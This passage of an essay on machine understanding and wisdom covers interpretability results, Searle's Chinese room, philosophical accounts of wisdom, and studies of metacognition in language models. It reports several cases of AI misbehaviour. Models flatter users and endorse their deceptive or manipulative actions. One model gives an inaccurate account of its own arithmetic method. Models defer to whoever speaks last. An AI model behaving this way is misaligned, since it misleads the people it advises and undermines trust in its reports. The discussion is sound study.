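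Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on networks trained on Othello. When the networks had to learn a new task about the board, they tended to treat two positions as alike if both allowed the same next moves. This fits with the earlier results. The probes showed that the network had a record of every square, and the interventions showed that it used the record to choose legal moves, but neither showed that it would use the whole board for anything else.

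### Tangled representations

Akarsh Kumar, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues raised a more general worry in 2025. They compared pairs of small networks that draw practically the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other in the standard way to copy the finished picture.

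The two networks were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight might open the skull's mouth or make it wink without altering the rest of the face. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture. No part of it corresponded to the mouth, and it drew the left and right halves of a symmetrical face by separate means. The researchers call such a representation fractured and entangled, and suspect that large models have the same problem. If so, this would help explain why a model can perform well on familiar cases and then fail oddly on slight variations of them.

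These networks are tiny and each draws only one picture, so reusing parts would help them much less than it would help a large model trained on varied data. The France and China experiment suggests that large models do reuse parts at least some of the time. Still, the pictures show that a network can produce perfect output in every case someone checked and yet be very poorly organised inside. Someone who defines understanding by abilities could reply that this difference in organisation does affect what the networks can do, for example when someone tries to get a skull with its mouth open.

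### Deep and shallow mechanisms together

Beckmann and Queloz accept most of this contrary evidence. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of deep and shallow mechanisms, several of which usually work on the same question at once. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path favours sports in general, and another links Jordan's name to basketball.

A language model can contain a mechanism that reasons correctly and still give a wrong answer. Researchers have found a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, whatever it is about, but other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible and can override it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. Jin and Harrasse give an example from 2023, in which GPT-3.5 failed when told to redefine pi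 as 500 and asked for its first digit. In their experiments on similar conflicts, larger models were more likely to fall back on what they had memorised.

A 2025 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues suggests that the two kinds of mechanism are partly separable. They removed the weights that seemed to matter only to a few particular inputs. The model then got much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

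Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also rely on shortcuts, but they think people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. They find little sign of such central control in language models, so they think even broad success doesn't earn a model the trust we would give a person who reasons from a few principles. This is a sensible warning about trust, but using shortcuts in some cases doesn't rule out understanding in others.

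### From structure to understanding

On a model-based view, these findings provide evidence that tests of behaviour could never supply. The trigonometric circuit and the Othello board correspond to the structure of their subjects, and the interventions show that the networks use them. The interventions also answer the worry about a man who has Newton's law encoded somewhere in his brain but constantly misapplies it, since altering a structure he never used would not change what he did.

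Beckmann and Queloz, however, call what they find only "functionally analogous" to core aspects of human understanding. For a functionalist, a system that has the functional counterpart of a state has the state itself, provided that the counterpart does everything that matters. The counterparts found so far do only part of it. A person who understands what the Golden Gate Bridge is can explain why it has towers, work out what would happen if a cable snapped, and recognize that she is not a bridge. The functionalist's doubts are therefore about how far a model's connections extend, and further experiments can reduce those doubts.

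Further experiments of this kind would not persuade a follower of Searle, because on Searle's view they show researchers more about syntax and nothing about meaning. The man in the room could look up the numbers for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, multiply them by ten and pass out Chinese sentences about an orange bridge without knowing that they were about a bridge. Searle could add that researchers named the feature, and they already knew what the bridge was.

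The point about names is partly right, since researchers do choose the labels and sometimes choose badly. But the effects of an intervention don't depend on the label. If nobody had ever called the direction "spider", replacing it with the other one would still have changed the answer from 8 to 6. The network's organisation is a fact about the network, as Chalmers argued about computation in general. This doesn't establish that the direction is *about* spiders, which still requires a theory of meaning. Someone who accepts an externalist or function-based theory can say that it is, because the model acquired it from people's writing about spiders. Searle accepted no such theory, and he could have continued to reject them whatever measurements of the network showed.

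Searle's position is somewhat weaker, however, now that we can read parts of the computation in some language models. He left the contents of his rulebook open, but these models contain intermediate steps that stand in the same relations to one another as spiders, legs and the number eight. If a neuroscientist found such steps in a Chinese speaker's brain, and could change the speaker's answers by changing them, we would take them as part of the explanation of how the speaker understands the question. Searle has to say that the same steps in a computer are not part of any such explanation because the computer lacks the brain's causal powers, and he never specified which powers those are.

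## Whether a computer could be wise

A language model may understand inheritance law well enough to explain a will and apply the law to an unusual clause. But a woman who asks it whether to sue her brother over the will needs more than legal knowledge. She has to judge how much the money matters compared with her brother, whether he would ever forgive her, and whether she is really angry about the will or about something that happened when they were children. People who judge such matters well are wise. Philosophers and psychologists have described wisdom in different ways, and a machine could meet some of their descriptions much more easily than others.

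### What people have meant by wisdom

Aristotle separated theoretical from practical wisdom. Theoretical wisdom is deep knowledge of the highest subjects. He thought Thales and Anaxagoras had it because they knew remarkable and difficult things, although they were ignorant of what was good for themselves. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life as a whole, not just about something narrower like health. It enables a person to decide what to do when courage seems to require one thing and humility another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), many philosophers would say that theoretical wisdom isn't wisdom at all, only extensive knowledge or deep understanding. A machine that proved new theorems might have plenty of theoretical wisdom but be unable to judge whether someone should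 sue her brother.

Another tradition comes from Socrates. In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi says that nobody is wiser than Socrates. He doesn't think he is wise, so he questions politicians, poets and craftsmen, and finds that they all claim to know things they don't. Knowing one's own ignorance isn't enough to make someone wise, though people often conclude from this story that it is what wisdom consists of. Plenty of people correctly believe that they aren't wise. A program would have this sort of humility if it ended every answer with "but I may be wrong", but it is much harder to know *which* of one's answers are likely to be wrong.

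Sharon Ryan argues in *Wisdom, Knowledge and Rationality* (2012) that a wise person is rational in her beliefs, actions and morals, and is deeply committed to becoming more so. She doesn't require the wise to have knowledge, because knowledge has to be true, and much of what Socrates and Confucius believed about the world was false. Dennis Whitcomb does require knowledge, both of how to live well and of academic subjects, but he thinks a wise person needn't live well or even want to.

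Psychologists have tried to describe wisdom in measurable ways. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) compares several of these attempts. The Berlin model treats wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. It has five parts: knowledge of human nature, strategies for dealing with life's problems, attention to social context, allowance for differences in people's values, and the ability to manage uncertainty. In Robert Sternberg's balance theory, wise people use what they know for a purpose, the common good, by balancing their own interests against those of other people and society, and the short term against the long term.

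The philosopher Jason Swartwood doubts that psychologists are measuring what philosophers mean by practical wisdom. Wisdom is an ideal of good judgement, so collecting data on how people reason can't by itself show which reasoning is good. His objection will also apply to any test of wisdom in machines.

### What understanding leaves out

On all these accounts, wisdom requires more than a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together. A wise person also knows what matters. A lawyer might predict exactly what a court would award and how the brother would react, and still think that only the money matters.

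One could reply that a person or a machine might come to understand what matters in life, like any other subject. Shane Ryan holds a similar view, that wisdom is mainly an understanding of how to live well. This view makes wisdom more like other kinds of understanding, but a difference remains. Someone who had the correct theory of well-being, and could prove that only pleasure is valuable in itself, might still be no help to a woman deciding whether to sue.

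Many philosophers also think that wisdom has to show in what people do. A man who knows that his drinking is ruining his marriage, and can explain why, understands his situation, but it would be odd to call him wise if he did nothing about it.

Wisdom also involves character, which people normally form through experience. Rosalind Hursthouse writes that people with practical wisdom can see that someone is hurt despite a smile, or that apparent brazenness is only embarrassment. Socrates had the courage to tell powerful people things they didn't want to hear. A person could understand psychology very well without being this perceptive or courageous.

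### Problems that calculation can't solve

The usual way to make a decision by calculation is to list the possible outcomes of each option, give every outcome a probability and a value, and choose the option with the highest total:

Σ (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

Suppose the woman has a 60 per cent chance of winning £50,000 and would otherwise lose £10,000 in costs. The total for suing is 0.6 × £50,000 − 0.4 × £10,000 = £26,000, and the total for doing nothing is zero. The calculation favours suing, but the brother doesn't appear in it.

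In the version of their paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that wisdom is for problems on which this sort of method fails. "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," they write. They list several ways in which a problem can be intractable, and each of them spoils some part of the sum:

- **The values may be missing.** Money and a brother may have no common scale. A decision can also change what a person wants, as having a child does, so that she can't use her present preferences to value the result.
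- **The probabilities may be missing.** Nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes. Tiny differences at the start may lead to very different results, the world may be changing too fast for past frequencies to be a guide, or the situation may be unlike anything she has met before.
- **The sum may be too long.** Even if every number exists, working out the best option could take more time or computing power than anyone has.

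A computer only calculates, but that doesn't mean it can't be wise. People have no procedure that is guaranteed to solve these problems either. They use rules of thumb, and a computer can use those too.

Johnson and colleagues divide the methods people use into two layers. The lower layer produces possible answers and includes rules of thumb such as "put family first", stories about how things might turn out, and formal tools such as a doctor's formula for scoring risk. There are too many of these methods, and they disagree. For example, "look before you leap" conflicts with "he who hesitates is lost".

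So people also need metacognition, which means monitoring and steering their own thinking. In this theory, they use it to seek the information a method needs, decide which method to follow when methods conflict, and check whether the result makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, Willa's children are quarrelling about money. She advises them to compromise because their relationship matters more in the long run, but she would question that advice if she noticed that one child was taking advantage of the other.

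### A cardiologist asks for help

Another of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history than she does. The table lists the steps in her decision, adds an imagined last step, and describes what a language model in her place would have to do.

| Step | What Daphne does | What a language model would have to do |
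|---|---|---|
| Having methods | She can use her own judgement, a risk formula or the advice of experts | Know the medicine, the formula and when each applies |
| Intellectual humility | She recognises that she doesn't understand the symptoms | Have an inner signal of doubt that is stronger when it is likely to be wrong, and act on it |
| Seeking another perspective | She asks the colleague who knows the history | Ask for what is missing and not fill the gap with a plausible guess |
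| Attention to context | She considers whether this patient is unusual in a way that limits what her colleague's expertise is worth | Notice the details that make the standard case a bad guide |
| Deference | She adopts his view over her own | Change its answer because he has better evidence, and not because he insists |
| Checking the outcome | She would stop if the resulting treatment included a drug the patient is allergic to | Check the recommendation before giving it, and follow up afterwards |

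A model can easily learn some medicine, but Johnson and colleagues think that current AI is weakest at the metacognitive steps, partly because of how engineers train it. Training usually rewards a model's outputs and not the reasoning that led to them. A person who rates an answer may like it for the wrong reasons, so a model could learn to copy the decisions of wise people without learning to choose between methods as they do.

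This is a fair worry, though it isn't a proof. The small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock was rewarded only for its answers, and it still developed a general method. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that the design of language models may be at fault, because nothing flows back from later layers to earlier ones while the model produces a token. But when a model writes out its working, any doubts it expresses become part of its input for later tokens. Researchers can test whether it makes good use of them.

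### Whether models know what they don't know

Psychologists study metacognition in animals by letting them skip trials. If a monkey tends to skip the trials it would have got wrong, it may have some sense of its own uncertainty. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea for models released between early 2024 and August 2025. He avoided asking the models how confident they were, because a model trained on many people's descriptions of their doubts can describe doubt convincingly without having any.

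In his Delegate Game, the model sees a hard question and can either answer it or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Suppose the model would get 50 out of 100 questions right and the teammate gets 60 per cent of any set right. If the model can't predict which questions it will get right, it should pass on all of them and score 60. If it could predict this perfectly, it would answer those 50 and pass on the rest, scoring 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80. Rough predictions help only a little. If the model would get 65 per cent right on the half that seem easy and 35 per cent on the half that seem hard, answering the first half and passing on the second scores 32.5 + 30 = 62.5.

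Ackerman found that many models tended to pass their teammate the questions they had got wrong earlier, even after he allowed for obvious signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. But the effect was weak. The strongest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better member would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another.

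Several models also made the mistake of passing more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Their decisions often followed their estimates of how many educated people would know the answer at least as closely as they followed their own earlier results. These decisions may have reflected how hard a question was for people, which isn't what Daphne needs to know about herself.

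A second game tested whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told each model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To do this well, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In a comparison condition, he told it only that the earlier answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best changed them only about half as much as they should have. For three OpenAI models, no other explanation he tested, such as random guessing, could account for the result on both question sets he analysed in detail.

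Another way to measure self-knowledge is to ask a model for its confidence in each answer and compare it with how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. To be useful, its confidence must also be sensitive, which means higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. A model that gives 70 per cent confidence for every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

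Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, review the research on both and conclude that models' sensitivity is generally weak to moderate. In some studies models did better than people, for instance at judging their own predictions of American football games, but these experiments were small. Models are often overconfident, and in one set of experiments they, unlike people, had trouble lowering their confidence after doing badly. When two models debate each other, both can be highly confident of winning, though at most one can win. In one study, writing out long chains of reasoning improved models' answers but made their assessments of those answers worse.

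These results make it hard to argue that models have no metacognition at all. But most of them come from questions with a right answer, and there is no answer to look up when scoring a model's confidence about the woman and her brother. Doing well on trivia is therefore evidence about only one part of what Johnson and colleagues mean by wisdom.

### Looking inward

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested more directly in 2025 whether a model can notice its own inner states. He found the pattern of activity that corresponded to a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. When he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something to do with loudness or shouting. It sometimes did so before the pattern could have affected anything it had written, so it wasn't just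 reading its own output. Even under the best conditions Lindsey found, the model succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time, and Liu and colleagues call the ability fragile.

Models also vary in how well they can explain their decisions, and the ability probably depends on the task too. The model that added 36 and 59 by parallel shortcuts described the method taught in school, which it hadn't used. In another study that Liu and colleagues review, GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, while the older GPT-4o was not.

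People aren't especially good at introspection either. Some psychologists think that when we explain our own choices, we mostly make up a plausible story afterwards, and that the story is useful because it constrains what we do next. If they are right, wisdom can't require accurate introspection, because then hardly anyone would be wise.

None of this requires the machine to be conscious. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) defines metacognition in AI by what it does. A signal of uncertainty counts only if the system can use it to change course, for example by looking something up or declining to answer. By that standard, a model that detects a gap in the patient's history but recommends a drug anyway lacks metacognition.

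### Flattery and good advice

The deference step in Daphne's case is a particular problem for language models, because raters tend to reward agreement. Engineers call a model sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and said they were more likely to use the model again.

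A woman who asks such a model about suing her brother would get very bad advice. The model might understand inheritance law and family quarrels very well but still lack the courage that Socrates had, or its equivalent in a machine.

Too little deference is also a fault. In Ackerman's game, some models were reluctant to pass questions to a teammate even when the teammate had never made a mistake. In 2025, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that models were too confident in their first choices but not confident enough once someone criticised them. Unlike Daphne, who defers because her colleague has read the patient's notes, a model that defers to whoever speaks last isn't humble in the relevant sense.

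Even so, in 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's answers to moral dilemmas as slightly more thoughtful, trustworthy and correct than those in The Ethicist, an advice column in *The New York Times*. This is evidence that a model can write what most readers recognise as good advice, but it is much weaker evidence of wisdom, because Cheng's participants preferred the advice that made them behave worse.

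Johnson and colleagues propose a more careful test. Researchers would give a model new and detailed dilemmas, including some that AI systems might face themselves, and trained raters would score its reasoning as well as its conclusion. A model could still learn to write phrases like "consider how your brother sees it" because raters reward them, so changing the dilemma would also help. If the researchers add that the brother forged the will, a wise adviser should think again about whether to put the relationship first, as Willa would. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test given in advance can replace seeing how a system's advice turns out in the world, so they want people to introduce such systems slowly.

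### Wise advice without a wise life

Suppose a future model passed all these tests and gave excellent advice to everybody. One might still object that it wasn't wise, because it had no life to live wisely.

Whitcomb imagines a deeply depressed man who knows a great deal about how to live well but has no ambition except to stay in his room. Whitcomb says he would take this man's advice to heart, wish him a return to health and think him wise. If Whitcomb is right, a person can be wise without applying that wisdom to their own life, and a machine might be wise too.

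Whitcomb's critics reply that a wise person with depression would try to get help. They think it is deeply irrational to know how to live well and refuse to try. The reply has some force against the man in his room, who is neglecting his life. It has much less force against a machine, because a language model may have no life to neglect. Similarly, a celibate priest who gives good advice about marriage isn't irrational for not following it himself.

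A critic could still say that the model would then be only a source of wise advice, like the Book of Proverbs, which contains wisdom but isn't wise. But the comparison fails in an important way, because a book gives the same advice to every reader, including those it doesn't suit, and the reader has to judge when to follow it. If a model can ask about the forged will and change its advice accordingly, it does part of that judging for the reader.

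Other philosophers think of wisdom as a skill. Swartwood compares it to the expertise of a firefighter, who often sees what to do at once but can also stop and think. If wisdom is a skill, machines might be able to learn it, since they have learned many other skills through training. Cheng-hung Tsai, who defends a version of this view, argued in 2020 that artificial wisdom is possible in principle. But his own theory of practical wisdom requires someone to know what well-being is, know how to achieve it, and succeed at living well. He thinks well-being has to do with the success of one's attitudes, such as getting what one wants. On that definition, a machine would have to want things before it could be wise, and whether language models have desires is disputed.

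Skill theories face a further difficulty, which Tsai acknowledges. Skilled people usually don't have to question the aim of their skill; a firefighter doesn't have to ask whether to put out the fire. A wise person does have to think about aims, and most chatbots are built to accept the ones they are given. If a woman asks for a threatening legal letter to her brother, a skilled assistant writes a good one, but a wise assistant might first ask whether she wants to send it. A program could ask that question, but a company may find that customers prefer a program that just writes the letter.

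### Emotion, mortality and responsibility

The philosopher Shannon Vallor draws on the Aristotelian tradition to argue against machine wisdom. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she argues that current AI systems reflect human thought without thinking, just as a mirror reflects a body without producing a second one.

The Catholic Church has reached a similar conclusion from different premises. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) treats intelligence as an essential part of how God created people in his own image. According to Andrea Tornielli's *AI* (2025), an article in the Vatican's newspaper, the document's view is that AI performs tasks but can't think. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the whole Church, Pope Leo XIV (2026) writes that these systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, don't mature through relationships, and bear no responsibility for consequences. He concludes that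 they don't understand what they produce, because they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective through which human beings grow in wisdom".

His conclusion about understanding is stronger than his reasons for it. In the paragraph before, he says that scientists don't yet know how these systems represent things or carry out their processes, so he can't be basing it on an inspection of how they work. His claims about how people become wise are better supported. But something people need in order to become wise may not be part of being wise. Most people learn to swim by practising in water as children, but someone who acquired the skill overnight could still swim. For each thing a machine lacks, we can ask whether lacking it would prevent a being with excellent judgement from being wise.

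Mortality is the easiest requirement to rule out. Knowing that we will die teaches us not to waste our time, and perhaps we wouldn't learn this otherwise. But the Greeks had an immortal goddess of wisdom, Athena. Descartes wrote that only God is perfectly wise. Leo XIV asks for help from the Spirit of wisdom, who he says has been in the world since its beginning. If such beings could be wise, then wisdom doesn't require death or a childhood, and if God is wise, it doesn't require gradual improvement either. These examples don't make a machine any more like God, but they do show that mortality isn't part of what we mean by wisdom.

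Whether wisdom requires emotion is a harder question. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who kept his intelligence after an operation for a brain tumour but felt very little. He made ruinous decisions about his work and money, and could spend hours on trivial choices. People seem to rely on emotion to decide what is worth attending to, and Elliot had lost that guidance. His case is good evidence that human judgement depends on emotion, but it doesn't show that anything capable of judgement must depend on it too.

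The traditions also disagree about what emotion contributes. The Stoics wanted the wise to avoid destructive feelings, and the *Bhagavad Gītā* describes the sage as unshaken by misfortune. A machine without feelings would have none to control, but it might miss things that a person would notice because she has been jealous or ashamed herself. If grief, for example, can be understood only through feeling, the machine will be a poor adviser to the bereaved, though it might still advise well on a career or a quarrel about money. Its wisdom would then be limited, as most wise people's is.

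An adviser can be wise without having to live with the consequences of the advice. Suppose a dying woman tells her children how to share the house. She won't be there if it goes badly, and they can't hold her responsible. We don't think her advice is any less wise for that, and people often take such advice particularly seriously. Not caring how it turned out for them would count against her. But she can care about the consequences without having to bear them, even if bearing consequences is how most of us learn to care.

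### Learning from life

Leo XIV describes machine learning as statistical adaptation to data and feedback, which he says doesn't imply inner growth. He contrasts it with the experience of people who grow through "choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity". But if a woman of twenty woke up with the judgement of a wise eighty-year-old, we would soon be asking for her advice. So growth over a lifetime seems to be a way of becoming wise rather than part of being wise.

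The route matters a great deal in practice, however, because it provides correction. The philosopher Matt Stichter has discussed the worry that people acquire skills through feedback but find it hard to tell whether they have made the right moral decision. People do get some feedback. A mother who forced her sons to share a business can see ten years later that they no longer speak. A language model usually gets no feedback on what happened after its advice. Its makers can easily find out whether the user liked the answer at the time, but rewarding the model for that tends to produce flattery. Engineers could in principle train a model on how things turned out years later, so this is a defect of present methods rather than of computers.

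Vallor's mirror raises a related problem. A model learns from writing that contains a lot of received wisdom, some of it bad. It was once common to advise wives to obey their husbands and slaves to be content. The wisest people of the time saw that this advice was wrong, and often suffered for it. A system that only reflected the common opinion of its day would have repeated the advice. But calling a model a mirror doesn't settle whether it can do better, which depends on its abilities. Researchers could look for cases where a model gives good reasons against a view that most of its training text supports and most of its raters share. Such cases would be hard to judge, because the researchers may share the view too.

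### Whether the wise must be good

Aristotle held that nobody can be practically wise without being good, but Whitcomb thinks even a deeply evil person could be wise. Much depends on whether by "wisdom" we mean a person's knowledge or their whole character. A swindler may know exactly what would make an old man's last years happy, and use this to sell him a worthless pension. We could call his knowledge of people deep, but it sounds wrong to call him wise.

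Unlike death or a childhood, concern for others is plausibly part of wisdom, and most psychologists' models include it. Johnson and colleagues point out that people who are good at the metacognitive side of wisdom also tend to care more about the common good, and they hope that wise machines might be the same. But they suggest that the two may go together partly because people deal with the same partners repeatedly and have reputations to protect, so considering others benefits them. A machine's circumstances could be quite different. It might become very good at recognising its ignorance and weighing perspectives, and use those abilities for whatever purpose it had been given.

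Smith and Haugeland made caring a condition of judgement, and a functionalist can define caring by what a thinker does when it conflicts with the thinker's other aims. For an adviser, the obvious test is whether it will tell people an unwelcome truth when they would reward it for a pleasant falsehood. In Cheng's results, leading models in 2025 did rather badly on this test, even though it involved ordinary quarrels that they probably understood well enough. Some people also fail it, and they can improve. Neither Vallor nor Leo XIV gives an argument that a machine could never come to pass it, unless one adds that real concern must be felt. Someone who adds that is making sentience a condition of wisdom, and needs to explain why a being that reliably acted for other people's good, even when this set back its own aims, would lack anything that wise advice requires.

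Johnson and colleagues also ask whether the wisdom of AI might one day exceed ours, and how we would know. We can judge a chess program by counting its wins, but advice wiser than our own might look mistaken to us for years, and we would struggle to tell it from advice that really was mistaken. If a machine persuades the woman to drop her case, she may see in time whether she is glad to have her brother at her table, but she will never find out what would have happened if she had sued.
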